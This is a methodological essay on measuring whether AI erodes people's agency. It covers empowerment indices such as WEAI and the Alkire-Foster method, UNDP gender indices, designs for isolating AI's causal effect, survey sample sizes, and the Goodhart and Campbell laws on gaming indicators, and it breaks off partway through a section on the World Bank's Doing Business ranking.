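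USAID, the American aid agency, chose five domains that matched its programmes' priorities. Each domain has a fifth of the weight, divided equally among its indicators.

| Domain | Indicators and weights | Example of an adequacy cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Input in farming decisions, autonomy (1/10 each) | Has some input in at least two types of decision, or could if she wanted |
| Resources | Owning assets, buying and selling them, credit (1/15 each) | Owns at least one major asset, alone or jointly |
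| Income | Control over its use (1/5) | Has a say over at least one source of income or major expense |
| Leadership | Group membership, speaking in public (1/10 each) | Belongs to at least one group |
| Time | Workload, leisure (1/10 each) | Worked no more than 10.5 hours in the past day |

A person who reaches the cut-off for an indicator is "adequate" in that indicator. She counts as empowered if the indicators in which she is adequate make up at least 80% of the total weight.

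Classifying every answer as adequate or inadequate makes it possible to combine measures as different as land and working hours, but it discards a lot of detail. If the cut-off on a test of reading tenancy agreements were 55 out of 100, someone whose score fell from 90 to 60 would still count as adequate. The limit of 10.5 hours is roughly one and a half times the median working day in the survey data. If a statistical office based a skill cut-off on the median in the same way and recalculated it each year, the cut-off would fall along with the population's skills. The office should instead base it on what the task requires and keep it fixed.

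The pilot also shows that an index can depend heavily on how it scores people to whom a question doesn't apply. About 23% of the sample in Bangladesh and 35% in Guatemala did no farming, and Alkire and colleagues counted these people as adequate in autonomy over farming. But they counted anyone whose household had not borrowed in the past year as inadequate in credit, because the pilot hadn't asked whether the household could have borrowed. Half the women in the Bangladesh sample lived in such households, which helps explain why only 39.6% were adequate in credit. An index of AI's effect on agency would need a rule for scoring people who don't use AI, and the rule would need to separate those who could use it but prefer not to from those who can't afford it.

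### How the Alkire-Foster method works

The formula behind the index comes from Sabina Alkire and James Foster, who developed it for measuring poverty. Each person gets a disempowerment score, which is the weighted share of indicators in which she is inadequate. Anyone whose score is above the permitted maximum, 20% in this case, counts as disempowered. The disempowerment index is then:

M0 = H × A

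H is the share of people who are disempowered, and A is their average disempowerment score. The empowerment score is 1 − M0.

Suppose five people answer questions on ten equally weighted indicators, and they are inadequate in 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 of them. If empowerment requires adequacy in eight, the last two people are disempowered. H is 2/5, or 0.4. A is the average of 0.3 and 0.5, which is also 0.4. M0 is therefore 0.16, and the empowerment score is 0.84. With other cut-offs, the same five people give different results:

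| Adequate indicators required | Disempowered people | H | A | M0 | Empowerment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Because M0 multiplies H by A, it falls when disempowered people improve, even if they remain disempowered. If the person inadequate in five indicators becomes inadequate in only four, H stays at 0.4 but M0 falls to 0.14. Analysts can also split M0 by indicator. If both disempowered people fail a test of unassisted reading, that test contributes its weight times the share of people who are disempowered and fail it, or 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The test has a tenth of the total weight but accounts for a quarter of the original M0, so a government would know to look at unassisted reading first.

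However, the method ignores changes among people who stay above the cut-off. This is reasonable in a poverty measure, which is meant to follow the poor, but it is a more serious problem for AI because many of the feared losses would begin among people who have plenty of agency. Suppose that five years later the same people are inadequate in 2, 2, 2, 2 and 5 indicators. The first two have lost agency, the fourth has gained a little, and the total number of inadequacies has risen from 11 to 13. M0 improves from 0.16 to 0.10 if the cut-off is eight adequate indicators, but worsens from 0.20 to 0.26 if it is nine.

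Seymour, Ferguson and colleagues (2023) report in *User Guide on the Project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (Pro-WEAI)* that the 80% cut-off came from comparing all possible cut-offs on the data then available, and that a similar analysis before a later revision found it still reasonable. Such a test can show whether countries change rank when the cut-off moves, but it can't determine the point at which a person becomes empowered. An office publishing an AI index should therefore give the trend under several cut-offs, and say so if they differ.

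### Weights and later versions

In the original index, control over income counts three times as much as owning assets, only because the income domain has one indicator and the resources domain has three. The 2018 version, designed for evaluating projects, has ten equally weighted indicators. Seymour and colleagues explain that they had no theoretical reason to rank one indicator above another, and that weights based on local priorities would have prevented comparisons between places. They also tried other weighting schemes to see how the results changed.

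Even when indicators are weighted equally, topics with more indicators count for more. Six of the ten indicators in the 2018 version concern a person's power to do things, and only one, active membership of a group, concerns what people do together. Collective agency therefore has 10% of the weight, compared with 20% for the leadership domain in the earlier version. In both versions, a woman can be inadequate on every collective measure and still count as empowered, because she is allowed to fall short on 20% of the total weight. An AI index that copied this design could classify everyone in a population as empowered even if they had no say over public decisions. The simplest protection is to publish collective measures separately, so that high individual scores can't offset low collective ones.

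Group membership is also a weak measure of collective agency, because it shows whether a person belongs to a group but not whether the group achieves anything.

The revisions also changed what counts as empowerment. A shorter 2015 version dropped the question about autonomy because respondents found it hard to understand, and the question about speaking in public because it was too sensitive in many places. Both were among the questions closest to agency. The 2018 version restored autonomy, using short stories about fictional people instead of the old questions, and added questions on confidence in one's abilities, attitudes to domestic violence and freedom to visit places such as the market.

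The revised index also raised several cut-offs, because Seymour and colleagues wanted to hold projects that aim to empower women to a higher standard. The original index required a woman to have some input in two types of farming decision. The revised one requires her to have input, or feel that she could, in every activity she takes part in. A woman who farms rice, poultry and fish but has no say over the fish would change from adequate to inadequate even if nothing in her life had changed. An AI index will need revising more often than this one, as the technology changes, so its publisher should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one round.

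The newest measure related to the index is the Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS), which takes less than 15 minutes and so fits into large official surveys. IFPRI's *Applying the Women's Empowerment Metric in National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)* describes 12 indicators in four domains, and according to IFPRI's *What is WEMNS?*, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Tanzania have included it in their national agricultural surveys. Yount, Quisumbing and colleagues (2026), in *Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)*, found only weak correlations between its sets of questions. Weak correlations make a single total a poor guide to its parts, though they aren't necessarily a flaw, because questions that all gave the same answer would be redundant. Yount and colleagues concluded that the metric needs more work before anyone can rely on it to compare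 countries, or women with men.

### UNDP's gender indices

UNDP has published composite indices built from national statistics instead of interviews about each person's life. Its Gender Empowerment Measure, launched in 1995, covered parliamentary seats, senior official and managerial jobs, professional and technical jobs, and earned income. *The Construction of a New Twin Set of Indices on Women's Empowerment* (Azcona, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) reviews the criticisms. Critics said the measure concentrated on elites and left out local politics and access to decent work, so a poor woman's position could change a great deal without affecting it. They also objected that UNDP's early gender indices adjusted a country's overall achievement for inequality instead of measuring the inequality itself.

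UNDP replaced the measure in 2010 with the Gender Inequality Index, which has a different flaw. It combines gaps between women and men, such as in schooling, with figures that exist only for women, such as maternal mortality. A country can do badly on it because its hospitals are poor, even if women and men have similar schooling and jobs. Rwanda ranked 93rd of 170 countries in the 2021 edition, largely because of maternal deaths, although 82.5% of women and 82.2% of men were in the labour force. In the World Economic Forum's index for 2022, which measures only gaps, Rwanda ranked 6th of 146. Much of that result came from the high share of women in its parliament, where the constitution sets quotas.

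Azcona and colleagues, who include staff of UNDP and UN Women, propose two indices to answer these questions separately. The Global Gender Parity Index compares women with men. The Women's Empowerment Index measures how well women are doing in absolute terms, and includes freedom from violence by a partner. Both are needed because women and men can be equal at any level of achievement. A country where 5% of women and 5% of men finish school has the same parity in schooling as one where 95% of each do.

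An AI indicator could use the same separation. To detect the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, one index could track what people can do, and another the share of important decisions that people still make. Merging the two would recreate the problem with Rwanda's rank, because a reader couldn't tell which one had changed.

The choice of indicators deserves as much attention as the formula. Azcona and colleagues started with 160 indicators and kept 11. They wanted each one to be relevant, reliable and useful for policy, to add something new, and to distinguish between countries. They also required that a higher value always be better or always be worse. AI adoption and the rate at which officials override AI recommendations would both fail that requirement, since very low and very high rates can both be bad signs.

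Lack of data then ruled out some of the most relevant candidates. Too few countries collect regular figures on who makes decisions at home or how people spend their time, so the indices include neither. The empowerment index relies on figures such as completed schooling, bank accounts and adolescent births, which are mostly conditions for agency or results of it. For the same reason, an AI index built from data governments already publish would probably use internet access and computing qualifications.

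An indicator's influence on an index can also differ from its official weight. The parity index gives its four dimensions equal weight, but the health figures vary little between countries, with ratios of women to men ranging only from 0.95 to 0.99. The health dimension has a correlation of 0.31 with the whole index, compared with 0.87 for participation in decision-making. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way, like the Archbridge Institute's on overall agency, would also have little influence on an AI index.

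### Losses that an average can hide

Azcona and colleagues build the Women's Empowerment Index by first rescaling each indicator to run from 0 to 1, using fixed limits. The upper limit for women's share of parliamentary seats is 75%, for example, so a parliament with equal numbers of women and men scores 0.67. They then take the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the indicators within each dimension, and the geometric mean across dimensions. For two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. It penalises unbalanced results, so a country can't fully make up for violence against women by doing well on schooling.

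That matters for AI because the main worry is that people will gain one kind of ability while losing another. Suppose a country's score for assisted capability (what people can do with AI) rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its score for independent skill falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted capability | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Independent skill | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.65 | 0.65 |
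| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Lower of the two | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The arithmetic mean doesn't reflect the trade at all. The geometric mean falls by only 0.03, even though people have lost half their skill. If assisted capability had reached 1.0, the geometric mean wouldn't have changed either, because a doubling in one measure cancels a halving in the other. Reporting the lower of the two measures would show a loss, but it wouldn't show any further gain in assisted capability. No formula can settle how much skill people should be willing to give up for better results, so the two figures should be reported separately.

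Averages across people cause a similar problem. Suppose nine in ten people rise from 0.60 to 0.66 on an agency index, while the remaining tenth, whose benefits now depend on an automated system, fall from 0.50 to 0.30. The national average still rises from 0.59 to 0.62.

M0 is better than an average here because it concentrates on people below the cut-off, but it can also mislead. Suppose that, in the first version of the five-person example, one disempowered person goes from three inadequacies to two and the other goes from five to six. Only one person is now disempowered, so M0 drops from 0.16 to 0.12. The index has improved, although the worst-off person is worse off and the total number of inadequacies is the same.

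Publishing results for separate groups shows differences that an average hides. Azcona and colleagues recalculated a version of their empowerment index by wealth for 110 countries. The overall average was 0.58, with 0.63 for the richest fifth of women and 0.52 for the poorest. They could break down only four of the ten indicators by wealth, so the true difference is probably larger. In Brazil, 70% of women in their twenties had completed upper-secondary school, but the share ranged from 39.4% in the poorest households to 94.8% in the richest. For AI, age, occupation, disability and dependence on public services could matter more than wealth. A survey has to include enough people from each group for the figures to be reliable.

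### Measures that contradict each other

All of this assumes that the parts of an index belong together, but Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018) argue in *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* that often they don't. They adapt a formula from the philosopher Gerald MacCallum, in which freedom always means that someone is free from some barrier to do or become something. People who agree on the formula can still disagree about whose freedom matters, what counts as a barrier and which goals are important. Gram and colleagues identify five such disagreements, which the examples below apply to AI.

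| Disagreement | A case where the two sides conflict |
|---|---|
| Individual or collective agency | A union forbids members to use AI so that employers still need them |
| Barriers inside a person or outside | A chatbot makes a claimant more confident, but no official will review her case |
| Motives for past choices or options for the future | A loan officer is content to have lost the power to decide loans |
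| Acting directly or through others | An AI system picks the electricity tariff a customer would have picked |
| A person's own goals or goals chosen by experts | A student is happy never to learn to write unaided |

An average is hard to interpret in such cases. Gram and colleagues discuss a woman with medical training whose husband forbids her to work. She gives up her career and is satisfied, because she wants to please him. She has lost empowerment if it means having options, but perhaps not if it means acting on one's own motives. Calling her half empowered would fit neither definition and wouldn't describe anything about her life. The same is true of the loan officer. Gram and colleagues cite the agriculture index among the attempts to combine such measures without fully checking that the reasons for each measure are compatible.

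One recommendation is to choose a primary measure in advance, justify the choice explicitly, and use other measures to test how far the conclusion depends on the researchers' own values. In studies of women's groups in rural Nepal, researchers used the Relative Autonomy Index as the primary measure, with questions about household decisions and a ladder of power as secondary ones. They found little evidence of an effect on any of them, so the choice of primary measure did not change the conclusion there.

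Gram and colleagues accept that measures which conflict in theory can rise and fall together in practice. Where young wives aren't allowed to leave the house to meet other women, more personal freedom would probably also help them act collectively. Their argument allows some indexes. An index could combine a test of unassisted reading with a question about whether an official will review an automated decision. These measure different things, but a gain in one isn't by definition a loss in the other. The argument does apply to pairs such as Sen's control and effective power, because delegating to a good AI system lowers control and may raise effective power.

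A university researcher can reasonably defend one side of such a disagreement, but a statistical office has less justification for doing so, because its figures are supposed to serve citizens on both sides. The office would do better to publish both measures and explain what each assumes.

### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that people notice it. Alkire and colleagues wanted a simple figure partly because governments had neglected empowerment, which was hard to quantify and compare. They quote Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, who said rankings lead to action because "nobody wants to end up at the bottom." UNDP's Human Development Index became famous with only three dimensions, while the US government's volumes of social indicators, with hundreds of charts, had little influence.

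An index built from individual answers can also show whether the same people are inadequate on several indicators, which a dashboard can't. Suppose a dashboard has ten indicators, and 20% of people are inadequate on each. The dashboard would look the same whether one person in five is inadequate on all ten or everyone is inadequate on exactly two. With the Alkire-Foster method and the usual cut-off, M0 is 0.2 in the first case and zero in the second. This works only if the same people answer every question. Many of the measures for AI come from different sources, such as a test of one sample, a company's chat records and a count of seats on public boards, so nobody can work out from them who has suffered several losses at once.

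Missing data is less of a problem for a dashboard than for an index. Azcona and colleagues had figures on women in parliament for 193 countries but could calculate their indices for only 114, because a country needs data on every indicator to be included. They suggest publishing dashboards alongside indices until coverage improves. An index can also largely duplicate an existing measure. The correlation between the Women's Empowerment Index and the logarithm of GDP per person is 0.83, so income alone accounts for about 69% of the variation in the index between countries. An agency index that tracked income or AI adoption that closely would attract attention but add little information.

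For AI, a short dashboard is on balance better than a single index. Most people want to know whether AI is making people more capable but less independent, and a total would hide this. The dashboard should be easy to read, with perhaps five figures on a page covering assisted capability, unassisted skill, pressure to use AI, the power to get decisions reversed, and human control of collective decisions. A headline figure could still give the share of people who fall below the cut-off on several individual-level measures at once, if one survey asked the same people about all of them. This share is easy to explain and would draw attention to people with losses of several kinds.

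## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Suppose the share of a country's adults who report little control over their lives rises from 30% to 33% between 2026 and 2030. These figures can't show whether AI contributed to the rise. Eleanor Sheldon and Robert Parke similarly argued in *Science* in 1975 that a descriptive series cannot measure the effects of a government programme, because other events over the same period also affect the series. According to *What Are Educational Indicators and Indicator Systems?*, researchers largely came to agree that indicators are no substitute for evaluating a programme.

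To estimate AI's effect, analysts need the counterfactual, the 2030 figure the same country would have had without the AI systems. If that figure is 30%, AI added three points. If it is 33%, AI made no difference. If it is 35%, AI gave some people more control and prevented a larger rise. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so analysts have to estimate it from people or places with less AI.

The share of adults who report little control could easily rise for reasons other than AI. Suppose 25% of adults under 65 and 45% of older people report little control. If the older group grows from 20% to 25% of all adults, the national figure rises from 29% to 30%, even though the rate within each group stays the same. Social media and insecure work may also have changed how much control people feel they have. Unassisted skill can also change for other reasons. Pupils who missed months of school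 during the pandemic are now entering adult samples, and NPR's *Does locking up a student's cellphone improve test scores?* (2026) describes American learning losses that date back to 2013, nine years before ChatGPT.

Analysts can correct for ageing by comparing people of the same age. Economic insecurity is harder to correct for, because AI may cause some of it. If a translator loses her clients to AI and then feels less in control, adjusting for her income would remove part of AI's effect from the estimate.

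### Choosing at random who gets AI

Researchers can assign access to AI by lottery, as in the skill trials. Comparing the groups fails if people ignore their assignment, if more people drop out of one group than the other, or if one group's access affects the other group. The comparison can measure the effect of using AI versus not using it only if one group goes without AI.

One large trial of chatbots and dependence had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants ended the study slightly less lonely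 on average but socialised slightly less. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT became lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after allowing for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation.

The random assignment provides better evidence about the different versions of ChatGPT, which were the subject of the preregistered research questions, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Controlling for time spent chatting, dependence was 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale with voice than with text. Even this comparison isn't fully random, because the version affected how long people chatted. People used the engaging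 voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so someone who typed for six minutes was probably a keener user than someone who talked for six. The first measurement of dependence also came after a week of use, too late for a true baseline.

The dependence scale measures distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. These feelings are related to independence, but the researchers did not test what participants could do without ChatGPT.

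Researchers can no longer keep AI from half a sample when most people can open a chatbot for free. They can pay people to stop using it, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, or randomly encourage some people to start. Suppose an offer of a free subscription raises regular use from 40% to 60%, and people who got the offer later score an average of one point lower on a test taken without AI than people who didn't. If the offer affected scores only through AI use, the 20% who started because of it account for the whole difference, and their scores fell by an average of five points. This estimate doesn't apply to people who would have used AI anyway or who wouldn't use it even with the offer.

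### Comparing places that get AI at different times

When an AI system reaches some places before others, analysts can use difference-in-differences. Suppose benefits offices in the north of a country get an AI adviser in 2027 and offices in the south do not. Staff in both regions take a test without AI before and after the northern offices get the adviser.

| | 2026 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
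| North | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| South | 62 | 60 | −2 |

effect = (North after − North before) − (South after − South before) = −5 − (−2) = −3

The change in southern scores shows how northern scores would have changed without AI, provided the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This parallel trends assumption can hold even though the south started two points higher. But if northern scores had already been falling by one point a year more than southern ones, two of the three points would have been lost anyway. Several rounds of data from before the roll-out would help to reveal such a difference.

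Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, applied the method to Facebook, which opened to American colleges one after another between February 2004 and September 2006. They matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a student health survey. In simplified form, their main equation is:

mental health = college group + survey wave + β × Facebook available + other characteristics + error

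The college group term removes lasting differences between colleges that got Facebook at different times, and the survey wave term removes anything that affected all students equally. β, the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival, is an increase of 0.085 standard deviations in an index of poor mental health. The researchers equate this to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

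Facebook came first to more selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues, who measured mental health but not agency, therefore checked whether trends were diverging before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time. They had no survey data on who used Facebook, so they estimated the effect of its arrival on everyone at a college, including the few who never joined.

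Staggered roll-outs can mislead when an effect grows over time. Suppose one office gets AI in 2027 and its staff lose two points that year and three more the next, while a second office gets AI in 2028 and its staff lose two points that year. Comparing the two offices' changes in 2028 would suggest that AI raised scores in the second office by a point. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each office only with offices that don't have AI yet, but they can't do so once every office has it.

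ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so there was no college-by-college roll-out to study. But hospitals, courts and benefits offices still adopt AI in stages. A government installing a system in 200 offices over two years could randomize the order. It would then have much less need to assume that early and late offices would have followed parallel trends without the system.

### Bans and outages

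A sudden ban reverses the comparison by taking AI away from people who already have it. Analysts have to assume that the ban reduced use, that nothing else changed at the same time, and that the comparison group shows what would have happened without the ban.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used the records of more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. On an average day, about 23% of users produced something. The ban changed this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it had no clear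 effect overall.

Less experienced users (those with newer accounts) seem to have produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. The chatbot's errors may have been slowing them down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, but they can't rule out that the chatbot was just a distraction.

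The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a short drop in software releases. The change of emphasis shows how much a conclusion from a few days' data can depend on the choice of outcome. Many Italians got round the ban, judging by a jump in searches for virtual private networks and in use of the anonymity network Tor. Other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, stayed available. The estimate therefore concerns public coding output after a partial loss of one chatbot, and none of the outcomes measures whether people could set their own goals. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the same ban to study knowledge sharing and skill acquisition. It compared Italian developers with developers in France and Portugal, and followed them after access returned.

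A ban can't recreate a society that never had AI. A programmer who forgot how to debug while using ChatGPT won't relearn it in a week, so a short ban is a better test of how well people manage without AI than of AI's total effect. Outages have the same limit, and many people will wait a few hours for the service to come back.

### What the school bans could show

The bans announced in New York and Los Angeles in September 2026 will last much longer. New York's one-year moratorium on generative AI covers nearly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade, or two-thirds of enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*). Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its estimated 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Neither district seems to have published an estimate of its ban's effect on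 pupils' skills or independence.

AI's effect on students will be hard to separate from the effects of other school policies. Associated Press' *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) describes several policies that changed at about the same time. New York recommended daily screen limits of 30 to 45 minutes for grades three to eight, and the state had approved a ban on phones in schools the year before. Los Angeles had just removed devices from its youngest pupils and blocked YouTube during the school day. If reading scores rise, any of these policies could be the reason. The study covered by NPR suggests that phone bans alone may raise scores, although earlier studies found otherwise.

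Comparing New York City with other districts in the state would control for the phone ban, provided the ban had the same effect everywhere. It would not control for the screen limits, which came with the AI ban. The city also lacks a good baseline, because officials admitted having little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). And pupils can still use a chatbot at home to do their homework. Compliance on homework and essays is one of the difficulties experts expect, according to *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026).

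New York's high schools may offer a better experiment. *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that at most 50,000 older students will get five approved AI tools. If more schools apply than the pilots can take, the city could choose among them by lottery and give students at the chosen and unchosen schools the same supervised test. This would measure the effect of supervised tools, not of chatbots used at home, but it could help address a complaint from campaigners quoted by Mills Rodrigo that the policy has no metrics for evaluating tools. The city would have to start soon because the policy could change. Both districts banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were reconsidering by the following summer.

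### Comparing heavy and light users

The cheapest design compares people who use AI a lot with people who use it little. This isolates AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise be alike, and they usually wouldn't be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people feel they have little control over their lives, and half of those 300 turn to chatbots for help and become heavy users, compared with 30% of the other 700. About 42% of heavy users and 23% of light users will then report little control, even if AI has no effect on anyone.

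*Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that people who used companion chatbots more had fewer people in their lives. They may have withdrawn from others because of the chatbot, or turned to it because they were already alone. Following the same people over several years helps because analysts can see which came first. But someone may start using a chatbot heavily in the same month she loses her job, and the job loss, not the chatbot, may explain a change in her answers.

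### Effects on people who don't use AI

Even a perfectly run trial of individuals can give the wrong answer for a society. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs and employers can offer ten interviews, so each applicant has a 10% chance. Researchers give 50 of them an AI system that improves their applications. Those 50 get seven of the interviews and the rest get three, so AI appears to raise the chance of an interview from 6% to 14%. Yet if all 100 get the system, each has a 10% chance again. The people without AI weren't a true counterfactual, because they lost interviews to applicants who had it.

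Institutions also adapt. Once most applications are fluently written, employers may stop reading them and rely on tests, contacts or an AI screener. A trial that ends after a month, while employers are still reading applications, will not measure this change.

Comparing whole communities captures some of these effects. Braghieri and colleagues estimated what happens when a whole college gets Facebook, whereas earlier experiments had paid individuals to use it less. For AI, researchers could offer a system to 20% of adults in some randomly chosen towns and 80% in others, then compare the people who were not offered it between the two groups of towns. If they do worse in the 80% towns, other people's use is affecting them.

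Even a comparison of towns misses effects that reach every town. In the Facebook equation, the survey wave term removes anything that changed for all students at once, including any effect that Facebook had on the whole country. If AI altered national politics or the labour market everywhere, comparing towns would remove that effect too. The losses of collective influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear are largely of this kind. Researchers could compare countries, but there are few of them, they differ in many ways, and AI crosses their borders.

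### Lost baselines and changing models

All of these designs need people or places with little exposure to AI, which are disappearing. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly, including over half the population in some countries. Non-users there tend to be unusual, for instance because they are very old or object to AI on principle. They also deal with employers and officials who use AI, so they can't show what life would be like without it. Asking people to remember how they managed in 2021 is a poor substitute because their standards may have changed since.

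Braghieri and colleagues had a baseline only because the health survey had started before anyone thought of using it to study Facebook. Its questions stayed the same from spring 2000 to spring 2008, then a major revision made later answers hard to compare. For AI, the skill surveys completed before or soon after ChatGPT's release can serve as the baseline, but few surveys of that period asked about pressure to follow advice or the power to get a decision reversed. Old exam scripts and case files could fill some gaps if examiners marked them alongside new ones without knowing the dates. Researchers can still collect a proper baseline in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where Bengio and colleagues think adoption is probably below 10%.

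The treatment also keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and newer systems can do much longer ones. The Italian result concerns the ChatGPT of 2023, and Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Facebook changed too. The early site had no feed of content, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a blog post about the study, points out, so the estimate can't simply carry over to social media today.

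Researchers could save a model that they can run themselves and, in every round of the experiment, randomly give some people the saved model, some the latest one and some no AI. If people's scores with the saved model fall from 70 to 66 while scores with the latest one rise to 80, the software has improved and people have become worse at working with the old model. Part of that fall may come from lack of practice with the old model, so the experiment still needs the group without AI.

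### How many people a survey needs

Even a simple rise from 30% to 33% takes a large survey to detect. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size if it is real. For simple random samples, the number of people needed in each wave is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the first share and p₂ is the second. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. With shares of 0.30 and 0.33, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,750 people per wave. A poll of 1,000 people per wave, a common size, would reliably detect only a rise of about six points or more.

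Interviewing people in clusters, such as several in one village, saves travel but adds less information per person. If clustering multiplies the variance of the results by 1.5, each wave needs about 5,600 people. Interviewing the same people in both waves can reduce the number needed. If their answers in the two waves correlate at 0.5, about 1,900 people are enough, as long as few drop out.

Those numbers are only for detecting a change. To show that the share rose by three points more in a region with AI than in a region without it, researchers need about 7,400 people in each region in each wave, or nearly 30,000 interviews. They must still assume that the two regions' trends would have been parallel without AI.

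## How indicators are gamed

A survey large enough to detect a rise of three percentage points can still mislead if someone with a stake in the result can influence it. Two laws from the 1970s describe this problem. The economist Charles Goodhart stated his at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. It holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He was thinking of central banks' targets for the money supply. His own account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), recalls that the old relationships seemed to break down most severely for the chosen targets, and calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

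Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, argued that the more a quantitative social indicator is used to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law concerns a number that stops being informative, and Campbell's law adds that pursuing the number can damage the thing it measures. One of his examples was American police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and a researcher who studied the practice believed that many confessed to crimes they had not committed.

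### Four ways a measure can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the failures covered by Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

Regressional failure comes from selecting on a noisy proxy. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, is choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. In the same way, the top scorers on any noisy test are partly lucky. If true scores and errors are independent and follow bell curves, then:

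expected true advantage = measured advantage × true variance / (true variance + error variance)

When the two variances are equal, a school that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points better.

Extremal failure happens when somebody pushes a proxy beyond the range where it worked. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* describes this type as harder to anticipate, because the proxy can stop working abruptly and with little warning.

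Causal failure happens when someone acts on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Children with many books at home tend to read well, partly because their parents read to them. A government that posted a box of books to every household would increase the number of books in homes but might not improve children's reading.

Adversarial failure occurs when people deliberately manipulate an indicator. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails to get rid of the city's rats, but rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

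Only adversarial failure requires anyone to cheat. The harm from over-optimising a measure also depends on the size of its worst errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising a measure past a certain point can be either useless for the real goal or harmful to it. Harm is more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a long-tailed distribution, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare.

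### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

*Doing Business* was an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized domestic company. By 2019 it covered 190 countries with 41 indicators on 10 topics, based on about 490,000 data points a year, according to an internal World Bank audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

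Most of the data came from lawyers, accountants and other experts, not from companies. An external review, also titled *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), explains that the experts judged what a hypothetical company would face if it obeyed every rule. For electricity, they counted the procedures for connecting a standardised warehouse, including applications, inspections and the final connection works (Conversable Economist, *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report*, 2021). Standard cases made countries comparable but did not account for rules that everyone ignored. Each topic had about seven experts per country on average, but often only one or two. Bank staff then decided the scores in discussion with the experts, which left room for judgement.

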